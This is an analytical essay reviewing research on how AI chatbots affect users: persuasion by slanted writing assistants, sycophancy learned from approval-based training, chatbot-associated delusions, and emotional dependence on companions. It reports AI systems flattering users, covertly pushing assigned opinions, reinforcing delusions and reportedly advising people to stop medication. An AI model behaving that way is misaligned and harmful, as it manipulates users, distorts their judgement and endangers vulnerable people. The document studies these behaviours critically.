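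In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, as a reply in a mock Reddit discussion. About a third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant, running on GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they stopped typing for about a second and a half. They could accept its suggestions word by word. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is either good or bad for society.

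People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explained some of the effect, since the people who wrote fastest were the most affected. But participants' own opinions also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The shift was 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, both small by the usual conventions.

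Only 10% of people whose views matched the assistant's slant, and 30% of those whose views it contradicted, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

The experiment had no group with a balanced assistant, and the survey came in the same session as the writing. A later experiment on the same subject fixed both problems. In a side test within the larger study *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable or balanced. The favourable chatbot shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later, so the effect is probably real and some of it lasts.

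It's less clear how the writing assistant changes people's minds. Their posts favoured its position from the first sentence, whereas they should have drifted towards it during writing if its arguments were what convinced people. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before the writers had worked out what they thought. The writers then spent their effort judging the suggested idea and building on it, instead of searching their memory for one of their own. Topics the assistant raised tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the analysis accounted for text the writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could change anything they liked.

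### Whether warnings help

In March 2026, the same research group published a follow-up with more than 2,500 participants and more contentious subjects, including the death penalty and whether felons should vote. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who didn't. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted their views. About three-quarters of the people with AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

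Mor Naaman, who worked on both experiments, told Scientific American that the team had tried warning people about the bias before the task and telling them about it afterwards, but "nothing helped" (*AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

Participants who learned of the bias afterwards still stood by their new opinions, probably because they didn't connect the information with themselves. Most hadn't noticed any change in their thinking, so they had no reason to reconsider. Their answers are therefore weak evidence that the new opinions were their own. A stricter test would show each participant how far similar people had moved and then ask again.

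Warning people that a chatbot was biased made its open persuasion somewhat less effective. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the view most economists hold. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who had read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less.

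Those people also argued back more, which suggests that the warning worked by giving them a reason to resist in a conversation where they could respond. Someone who is shown suggested words while writing a sentence has less opportunity to argue back. The result also shows that resisting AI isn't always good for a person's judgement, because the people who were warned kept more of their misconceptions.

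### How often a slant reaches people

In all of these experiments, researchers told participants what to write or talk about. In the main part of their study, Velez and colleagues let people choose their own topics. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants had a single open conversation on the subject, and their views moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

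The chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers added features to the app to encourage talk about the economy. When the subject did come up, the chatbot usually gave it only a sentence or two. Users whose conversations offered more opportunities saw more arguments about basic income but were no more persuaded.

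This was deliberate persuasion, but if a hidden campaign on one issue barely changes people's views, an accidental slant on that issue should have no more effect. The result is less reassuring about a slant that affects many subjects at once, or about writing tools, which make suggestions just as people are deciding what to say. How much these matter depends on how often people form political opinions with AI, which the writing experiments can't show. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for one week in September 2026, when about 5.75% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

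Writing assistants don't always change users' opinions. Lisa Argyle and colleagues tested one in *AI Chat Assistants Can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), which Bengio and colleagues cite as an example of AI's benefits. Argyle's team paired Americans who disagreed about gun control and had GPT-3 suggest more considerate wording for messages they had already drafted. Participants reported better conversations, and their views on guns did not measurably change, possibly because the suggestions came after they had decided what to say. Naaman told Science News that he now writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI.

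### How models learn to agree

Jakesch and colleagues had some trouble getting their GPT-3 writing assistant to keep promoting the opinion they had assigned it. When a writer argued strongly for one side, the model tended to continue arguing for that side, even when instructed to favor the other. To prevent this, they had to insert a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

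Training can strengthen a chatbot's tendency to confirm users' opinions, as *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains. A model first learns to predict text. Developers then ask people to score samples of its answers, and adjust it to produce more answers like those that scored well. But people like to hear that they are right. If thousands of raters give slightly higher scores to answers that confirm their opinions, the model learns to confirm opinions. The developers wanted helpful answers and used approval as a stand-in, but a helpful answer can score poorly when it is unwelcome.

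*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the writer of every post to be in the wrong. In 51% of cases on average, the models responded that the writer was not in the wrong. Reddit voters can be wrong and may be harsher than most people, but a model that sides with the writer this often is not much of a check on the writer's own view.

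### What agreement does to judgement

Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Some got a sycophantic chatbot and others got one that did not automatically take their side. On a seven-point scale, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right than the other group did, and half a point lower on willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. The published version of the study had more than 2,400 participants across its experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. The Decoder reports that the effect was no smaller when the chatbot wrote in a neutral, machine-like tone, or when people knew the advice came from an AI.

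These were intentions, and nobody checked whether the participants later apologised. In another of the experiments, participants read about other people's quarrels, and Scientific American reports that the model compared with the sycophantic one was instructed to be critical but polite. The two groups could therefore differ because agreement made people surer that the person in the story was right, because criticism made them less sure, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives.

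For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three political experiments with 3,285 people and four language models. They concluded that people's preference for agreeable chatbots, and their failure to notice the flattery, could create "echo chambers".

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner. A sycophantic system selects evidence to fit the user's hypothesis, and the user treats it as a fair sample. Suppose a user is trying to work out a rule that generates numbers. Her hypothesis is that it generates only even numbers, but it actually generates odd and even numbers with equal probability. She starts out considering the two possibilities equally likely. An even number is certain under her hypothesis and has a probability of one half under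 the alternative, so each even number she sees should double her odds. If the AI shows her five even numbers because they fit her hypothesis, her odds rise to 2⁵, or 32 to 1, and she is about 97% sure of something false. A fair sample of five would have contained at least one odd number 31 times out of 32, and a single odd number would have refuted her hypothesis.

Every number the AI showed her fit the rule, so checking its answers for errors would not have helped. She would have needed to know how it chose the numbers. If she had known that it would pick even numbers whichever rule was true, she would have learned nothing from them and stayed at 50-50.

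The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. On average, AI advice moved people away from their initial leanings, and it made them more accurate where there was a right answer. Most of the experts who made predictions beforehand had expected the advice to push people further towards those leanings. The model was measurably sycophantic, both in its flattering language and in the considerations it mentioned, and making it more sycophantic weakened the benefit.

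This result conflicts with the others less than it seems to, because Cheng and colleagues compared one chatbot with another, while the decision experiment also tested whether people did better with AI advice than without it. A flattering adviser who knows a lot can be better than no adviser and still worse than a frank one. Much probably depends on how much the adviser knows that the user doesn't. A chatbot can supply facts about a pension, but if the user describes a quarrel with a friend, it has only the user's account.

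Users seem to rate chatbots lower for being frank, at least slightly. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 on respect, compared with 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one. Ratings of the ordinary version did not differ significantly from those of the sycophantic ones, so it may already have been about as agreeable as people wanted. People didn't talk to the sycophantic versions for longer, though, and conversations with every version ran to between three and four exchanges.

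### Chatbots and delusions

A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. It is one symptom of psychosis, which can also involve hallucinations and disordered thinking. According to *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), most reported cases of what journalists often call "AI psychosis" involve delusions, often grandiose ones, rather than the other symptoms. Some researchers therefore prefer the term "AI-associated delusions".

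Dohnány and colleagues propose that a chatbot and a vulnerable user can strengthen each other's errors, as in *folie à deux*, a condition in which two people share a delusion. For example, a man who suspects that his coworkers are plotting against him might tell a chatbot, which takes the suspicion seriously. He becomes surer of it and writes his next message as though the plot were a fact. The chatbot adapts its answers to the conversation, so it begins to treat the plot as a fact too. A friend would probably object at some point, but he may be seeing less of his friends, and if the chatbot objects, he can start a new conversation. Dohnány and colleagues think the risk is greater for people who are isolated and for those with psychosis, who tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence.

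To test the idea, they ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. But no people took part, and the researchers had told some of the simulated chatbots to reinforce paranoia, so the result shows little more than that the loop can happen. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can spiral into false belief with a sycophantic chatbot. If the model is right, the loop would not require mental illness, though mental illness would make it worse.

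The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard has suggested a related mechanism for mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. In *Emotion Contagion through Interaction with Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2025), he argues that a user's mood may spread to the chatbot's replies and back again, which could help start or prolong a manic episode. He has also written that chatbots might amplify delusions in people already prone to them.

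### The cases and what they can show

Bengio and colleagues cite the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, whom a British court jailed for setting out to kill the Queen with a crossbow. In the weeks before his arrest in 2021, he discussed his plans with "Sarai", a chatbot companion on the app Replika. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) argues that the chatbot helped him record and develop his "mission". Doctors judged that he was suffering from psychosis, but nobody can say whether he would have acted without Sarai.

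Other cases are just as hard to interpret. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) summarises clinical reports of a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could digitally resurrect a dead sibling through a chatbot, and of a 41-year-old man who developed delusions about AI after using it heavily at work. The woman had gone 36 hours without sleep and had recently resumed taking stimulants. The man was taking hormones, barely sleeping, and had a history of drug-induced psychosis. Any of these factors could have caused an episode, and the chatbot may have influenced only what the delusions were about. The evidence for a chatbot's influence is stronger in cases where one reportedly told people to stop taking prescribed medication, since stopping can itself make someone ill.

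Larger collections of cases have the same weakness. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) cites a review that found 17 possible cases in the media, none of them clinically validated. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites a more systematic search of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful. The notes are better evidence than news stories because they were written by clinicians who saw the patients. But the search would miss anyone who never mentioned a chatbot, and the notes can't show how the patients would have fared without one.

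In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that there was no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. Later work does not overturn this. It strengthens the case that chatbots have worsened some people's delusions, but not the case that they cause illness in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Illness could also lead to heavy chatbot use, since someone entering a manic episode may well stay up all night talking to a chatbot. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but this doesn't show that chatbots are the cause, since some people in any population that large will be ill. To find out, researchers would need to follow heavy users and similar people who use chatbots little, and compare how many in each group become ill.

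In December 2025, US attorneys general warned large technology companies about "delusional" outputs from their AI systems, according to a news report that *DelusionEval* (2026) cites.

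## Emotional dependence on chatbots and AI companions

Few people develop delusions while using a chatbot, but many grow fond of one, and companies design AI companions to encourage this. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) cites more than 30 million registered users for the companion app Replika and 20 million users for Character.AI, where people talk to ready-made characters or create their own.

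The safety report's definition of emotional dependence comes from psychological research on dependence on other people. The definition includes intense emotional need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and patterns of thought and feeling such as self-deception and persistent negative feelings.

Much of the research measures something milder than emotional dependence. A widower may be attached to his AI companion, enjoying its messages and knowing he would miss them, but still happily go away for a week without it. A novelist may spend five hours a day on Character.AI trying out dialogue and feel nothing for the characters. A student may keep opening the app at three in the morning when she doesn't mean to, and neglect her coursework, which is closer to addiction. An emotionally dependent man needs the chatbot to feel all right. He might cancel an evening with friends because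 he thinks the chatbot would be hurt, and tell himself that he could stop whenever he liked.

The student and the dependent man have lost some of their self-regulation, and with it some autonomy. The widower is fond of a chatbot and the novelist uses one a great deal, but neither has lost self-regulation or autonomy.

*Too Human and Not Human Enough* (Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit forum for Replika users. It found that some users were submissive towards the chatbot, feeling that it had needs and emotions of its own that they had to look after. The study was qualitative and used people's accounts to work out what dependence on a chatbot is like. It is good evidence that the pattern exists, but it can't show how common it is.

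*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues with 149 people. Participants encouraged to talk to a chatbot every day about social and emotional matters became more attached to it but not more dependent on it.

### Companions and ordinary chatbots

According to the report's box on companions, people sometimes form relationships with ordinary chatbots while using them for work. Its source is a study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues of 1,506 of the top-ranked posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with more than 27,000 members. In 10.2% of cases, the relationship had developed unintentionally from productive use, such as solving a problem together. In 6.5%, the person had set out to find a companion. ChatGPT appeared as the partner more often (36.7%) than Character.AI (2.6%) or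 Replika (1.6%).

Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally", but these numbers don't support so strong a claim. About 83% of the sample fell into neither group, presumably because most posts don't explain how the relationship began. Replika users have their own forum, so few of them would post in this one. A language model labelled the posts, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of a second model.

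Treating such forums as collections of case histories is also risky. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) used language models to sort 5,504 posts from eight companion communities on Reddit. Only 45% were about the writer's own relationship with a bot, even though the search favoured words about relationships and attachment. Still, a few clear cases are enough to show that people can fall in love with a general-purpose chatbot, and r/MyBoyfriendIsAI has many, including members who wear wedding rings.

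Conversely, many people use companion platforms without looking for a companion. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason, but 51% described their relationship with their chatbot in words like "friend" or "romantic partner". *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed up with some of these participants about a year later. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship had risen from 173 to 217.

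JCOTS, a commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, concluded in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that separating companions from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship is not meaningful for policy. The report traces the risks to the underlying language models and to design features such as sycophancy and prompts that prolong a conversation. In *AI Companions*, a Stanford report published in September, Linthicum, Hancock and colleagues (2026) similarly call companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category".

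I think this is right about where the risk can arise, but chatbots may not all carry the same amount of it. An app that tells its users it misses them may well foster more dependence than one that doesn't, but nobody has run a long trial comparing the two. The blurred line also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because some of the studies that Bengio and colleagues cite on AI companions tested ChatGPT. People who talk to it for five minutes a day because a researcher asked them to are very different from people who consider themselves married to it.

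### OpenAI's figures

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* gave the first large-scale estimates of emotional attachment to a general-purpose chatbot. It estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The estimate of 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania comes from the same post.

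These small percentages of a large user base amount to many people. At 700 million weekly users, the figure in the safety report, 0.15% is 1.05 million people and 0.07% is 490,000. The report gives only the second total. Platformer, a technology newsletter, applied the same rates to 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million and 560,000.

The share of messages helps show what the company was counting. If 0.15% of users send the 0.03% of messages that show attachment, they each send, on average, one such message for every five messages of any kind that the average user sends. If the average user sends 25 messages a week, for example, users in the attached group send an average of five that show attachment. Some no doubt send hundreds, so many others must send only one or two.

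To get these rates, OpenAI worked with mental health experts to describe worrying conversations, then estimated how much of ChatGPT's traffic fitted the description. For attachment, its researchers looked for signs that someone had become attached to the model at the expense of other relationships, their wellbeing or their obligations. Outside researchers can't repeat this because they don't have the conversations.

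OpenAI itself warned that small errors matter a great deal when measuring something this rare. If the method wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, the false alarms alone would come to 0.1% of users, or two-thirds of the reported rate. The method could just as easily miss dependent users, who may never write anything that reveals their dependence and may do most of their talking on another app. OpenAI also tests how well its models handle emotional reliance, but the results can't show how common dependence is. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the test cases were deliberately difficult and the error rates do not represent average traffic.

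Bengio and colleagues cite the 0.15% figure as evidence that some users have developed, or are at risk of developing, "pathological emotional dependence". That is stronger than OpenAI's phrase, "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". OpenAI's criteria are closer to dependence than "attachment" suggests, because they include harm to the rest of a person's life. But they don't cover craving or submission, and a week's messages can't show whether a pattern lasts. The safest reading is that about a million people a week write to ChatGPT in ways that would worry a clinician, and an unknown share of them are dependent on it.

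### What the trials found

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

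Across all groups, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the results can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

In the study's most discussed result, people who spent longer with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable than others who had started with similar scores. They also scored higher on a separate scale of problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages other parts of life. Although the trial was randomised, people chose how long to talk, so these findings are correlations. Someone having a bad month may turn to ChatGPT more often and also end the month lonelier. The range of use was also narrow, with an average of just over five minutes a day and less than 28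 for the heaviest user.

The comparisons between groups are better evidence, though still imperfect. People with either voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, once the analysis held time spent constant. But voice led people to talk for longer, an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice against 4.4 minutes with text. Because the treatment changed time spent, adjusting for it partly undoes the randomisation by comparing typical voice users with unusually keen typists. Any advantage of voice also shrank or disappeared among the heaviest users.

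People assigned to personal topics, such as what they were most grateful for, ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own topics. Among people who talked for longer, dependence rose more steeply in those assigned impersonal topics. I think this is only weak evidence against the idea that intimate conversation leads to dependence, because dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week, and more than 70% of the participants had never used a companion app.

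Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and whether they feel they belong. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end. More vulnerable people, such as those with mental health conditions or low self-esteem, did not report larger effects on their social lives than others.

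With fewer than 80 people in each group, a trial like this can reliably detect only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

Bengio and colleagues cite this trial as finding no measurable effect on emotional dependence, but Guingrich and Graziano measured habit, not dependence. Four weeks after the trial, they asked people whether they had carried on with their assigned activity. In the Replika group, 14 of 65 had, compared with 40 of 65 in the word-game group. Replika was evidently not very habit-forming for people who were paid to try it. But plenty of people do a crossword every day without craving it, and some of the 14 who kept using Replika could have been dependent on it.

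*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the main experimental evidence of a benefit, from six studies. In one, a single session with an AI companion reduced people's self-rated loneliness about as much as talking to another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos did. In another, using a companion over a week also made people feel less lonely. A further experiment compared a companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and with a much simpler chatbot. Its results suggest that companions help largely by making people feel heard.

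Asking people how lonely they are just before and just after a conversation may suggest to them which answer the researchers hope for. De Freitas and colleagues asked only afterwards in their last study, and the effect remained. The larger limit is that they measured short-term relief from loneliness. A long phone call can make someone less lonely for an evening without changing how many friends they have, and a week is too short to find out whether this kind of relief leads to lasting change.

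### Surveys of established users

Short trials mostly recruit people who weren't looking for a companion. Surveys reach those who were, at the price of losing the random assignment.

Bengio and colleagues' chart of people's reasons for using companions comes from *Chatbot Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2024), a survey of 404 adults who had used one at least weekly for a month or more. The most common reasons were enjoyment and curiosity. How much people used their companion did not directly predict loneliness, but lonelier users tended to be more neurotic, to have smaller social networks and to show signs of problematic use. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless list the survey among studies that link loneliness to heavy use, though its results fit a link to compulsive use much better.

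The 2025 survey of Character.AI users also found that the kind of use mattered more than the amount. People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing on average. But among people who used them equally intensively, those who did so mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing, and the gap was wider among those who used chatbots most and those who confided in them most. Zhang and colleagues also found lower wellbeing among companionship users when they classified participants by their own descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot, or by the chat histories that 237 of them donated. They did not find the same widening of the gap with these classifications, so that result is less certain.

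People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that companionship use went with better wellbeing among these people, or even with a smaller deficit, as would be expected if chatbots made up for missing friends. They added that unhappy people may seek out AI companions, in which case the chatbots need not have made anyone unhappier.

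The follow-up, published in September 2026, was designed to test whether chatbot use or lower wellbeing came first. It reached 439 of the 1,182 people in the baseline survey, an average of 12 months later. How much someone used Character.AI at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later. There was an indirect link, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people using chatbots heavily at the end had slightly lower wellbeing.

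Zhang and colleagues also tested whether chatbots displace human company. People whose intensity of use at the follow-up was one standard deviation above average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had wellbeing about 0.14 standard deviations higher. The effect of chatbot use on wellbeing through less time with others is the product of the two, or roughly 0.02 standard deviations. That is too small to notice in any one person, although it could still matter if it were real and built up over many years.

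The apparent effect may not be real. The survey measured time with other people only at the follow-up, at the same time as wellbeing and current chatbot use, so the analysis can't show which changed first. Someone who loses touch with his friends, for example, may turn to Character.AI afterwards. The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the survey platform. Those who returned had initially been less happy and had used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections rely on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

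| Study | People | Length | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Six separate studies | One session to one week | Before and after; other activities | Less lonely after using a companion |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183, of whom 155 finished | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness or social health |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Longer daily use went with more loneliness and dependence |
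| Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes | 404 regular users | One survey | Heavier and lighter users | Amount of use did not directly predict loneliness |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | 1,131 users | One survey | Companionship and other uses | Lower wellbeing among those seeking companionship |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 439 of 1,182 users | About 12 months | Heavier and lighter users | Very small indirect link to lower wellbeing |

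### Why the results conflict

Some of these results would differ even if every study were perfect. Suppose people who download a companion app start at 6 on a ten-point loneliness scale, the app lowers this to 5, and everyone else stays at 3. A researcher who measures users before and after will find that the app reduces loneliness. A researcher who surveys users and non-users afterwards will correctly find that users are two points lonelier, but that comparison doesn't show the app's effect.

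The reverse can also happen. People may download an app at the worst point of a bad patch, when most would soon have felt better anyway. In a before-and-after study, the app would then appear to have caused a recovery it had nothing to do with. Studies therefore need a comparison group, and the choice of group affects the result. If Replika is better than sitting alone but no better than a daily puzzle, a trial would show a benefit if the comparison group did nothing, but not if it played Wordle.

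Trial participants also used chatbots far less than some established users do, for only five or ten minutes a day over a few weeks. Nearly half of the people in the first Character.AI survey had been on the platform for more than a year. If dependence takes months to develop, short trials will miss it. If it develops only in a small minority, as OpenAI's figures suggest, a trial with 78 people in its chatbot group would probably include no cases. A rate of 0.15% is about one case per 670 users.

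People's initial loneliness may influence how companions affect them, as well as whether they use one. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) proposes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a person brings to it. It draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, some of whom were doing well and others badly. Accounts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI fit the idea. One member with borderline personality disorder wrote that talking to her companion calmed her and left her with more energy for her human friends, while another found a week without access to theirs crushing. But interviews at a single point in time can't rule out the simpler explanation that some people would have done well, and others badly, with or without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano's trial found no difference between vulnerable and other participants, which is mild evidence against amplification.

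Even the same person may give different answers depending on the research method. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) points out that most evaluations of companions rely on interviews and surveys, which can miss long-term effects and be distorted by faulty memory. A user who feels defensive about the relationship also has reason to describe it favourably, while one who has just left it may describe it unfavourably.

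Bengio and colleagues fairly describe the evidence as mixed, but their citations make the evidence on both sides look stronger than it is. They cite five works for the statement that heavy use of companions goes with loneliness, dependence and less contact with other people: an editorial, a magazine feature, the survey of 404 users, the ChatGPT trial in which people chose how long to talk, and the Replika study by Laestadius and colleagues. The Replika study is qualitative, so it can't establish a statistical association. In the next sentence, they cite the same study for the claim that chatbots can reduce loneliness. The posts it analysed contain both kinds of story, but neither is a measured effect.

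Seven months after the safety report, Linthicum and colleagues reached much the same conclusion. Their report came out of a November 2025 workshop that Stanford organised with Anthropic, with participants from OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI. They write that companions reduce loneliness and give people somewhere to practise social skills, but that the same features can produce dependency and isolation. They conclude that the net effect is still an open empirical question. Their report is not independent of the evidence above, because the team behind the Character.AI surveys helped to write it. The companies at the workshop also had an interest in the question being left open. But the year-long follow-up, published in the same month as their report, gives no reason to disagree.

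To settle the matter, researchers would need to recruit lonely people who want an AI companion, give one to a randomly chosen half, ask the rest to wait, and track everyone's dependence for a year with a proper measure. The study would be slow and expensive, and researchers would struggle to stop people in the waiting group from using ChatGPT.

### Children and teenagers

The trials and surveys above studied adults, but much of the public worry is about young people. JCOTS cites Pew Research Center figures showing that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots and 28% use them almost daily. The 2026 follow-up of Character.AI users cites a national survey by Robb and Mann (2025), in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion and more than half used one at least a few times a month.

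Taken literally, these two surveys imply that more teenagers have used companions than use chatbots at all. Part of the gap must be the difference between having tried something and using it now. The rest probably comes from how teenagers understand the word "companion", which they may well apply to an ordinary assistant. The larger number is therefore poor evidence that most teenagers have the kind of relationship the word suggests.

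JCOTS suggests that minors may be more susceptible to emotional harm because of their stage of development, but it describes the scientific evidence on them as limited and notes documented harms among adults too. Several teenagers have died by suicide after long and disturbing conversations with chatbots, including one in 2024 who had used Character.AI extensively. These cases justify a close examination of how the products respond to a child in distress. We can't tell from them how often chatbots make young people worse or how often they help someone keep going, because newspapers report deaths but not the crises that people get through.

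In *AI Technology Panic*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice, at an average age of about 13. Those with more anxiety and depression in the first survey were more likely to be dependent on AI in the second, mainly because they used it to escape or to socialise. Dependence in the first survey did not predict worse mental health in the second. Bengio and colleagues cite the study as evidence that existing vulnerabilities drive heavier use, but they don't mention that it was about adolescents or that it found no effect in the other direction.

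This is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it seems. Two surveys can miss harm that takes longer to appear, or that happens quickly and to only a few people. The study also measured dependence on AI in general, so a girl who felt unable to do her homework without a chatbot might have counted as dependent even if she had no emotional bond with it.

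## Whether individual effects add up to a systemic risk

Smoking and bank failures can both harm a whole society, but in different ways. Smoking harms many people one at a time, and the total harm is the sum of the cases. When a large bank fails, it can bring down other banks, and people who never dealt with any of them may lose their jobs.

Bengio and colleagues count a risk as systemic if it results from the wide use of highly capable AI, so harm to many separate people, like the harm from smoking, is enough. If a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users makes a small share of them dependent on it, the risk is systemic in this sense even if none of those people affects anyone else. Many readers will take "systemic" to mean something closer to a bank failure, where the harm spreads from one institution to others. Bengio and colleagues raise that possibility too, near the end of section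 2.3.2, where they write that losses of individual autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems and eventually cross thresholds that trigger wider effects.

They don't spell out the argument. A full version would need five premises:

1. Using AI weakens some people's competence or judgement.
2. So many people use so few models that the same errors and habits spread widely.
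3. The effects accumulate across economic, political and social systems.
4. People with weaker judgement do a worse job of overseeing AI systems and institutions.
5. Past some threshold, the damage is hard to reverse.

### Weaker judgement and shared errors

The best evidence that AI weakens some people's competence comes from experiments in which learners practised with AI and then did worse alone. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) also describes a year-long study of cancer specialists, in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. The main objection is that people whose abilities are already weaker may use more technology. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that existing cognitive or behavioural problems often predict heavier use, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Randomised experiments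 avoid this problem, but most last minutes or weeks.

The premise covers only "some people", and read that way it is the best supported of the five. Nobody knows how large the effect is in ordinary life, but even a small loss could matter if everyone suffered it. If a skill follows a bell curve and everyone's ability falls by 0.2 standard deviations, the share of people who reach the level that used to mark the top 2.3% falls to 1.4%, a drop of about two-fifths. But the loss is unlikely to be so even, since the most experienced people were the least affected in some of the medical studies.

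The figures on how widely people use AI are strong. Hundreds of millions of people use the leading systems every week. Bengio and colleagues also report that 46% of American workers were using general-purpose AI by mid-2025, up from 30% at the end of 2024. But use varies between countries, from more than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under 10% in many poorer countries.

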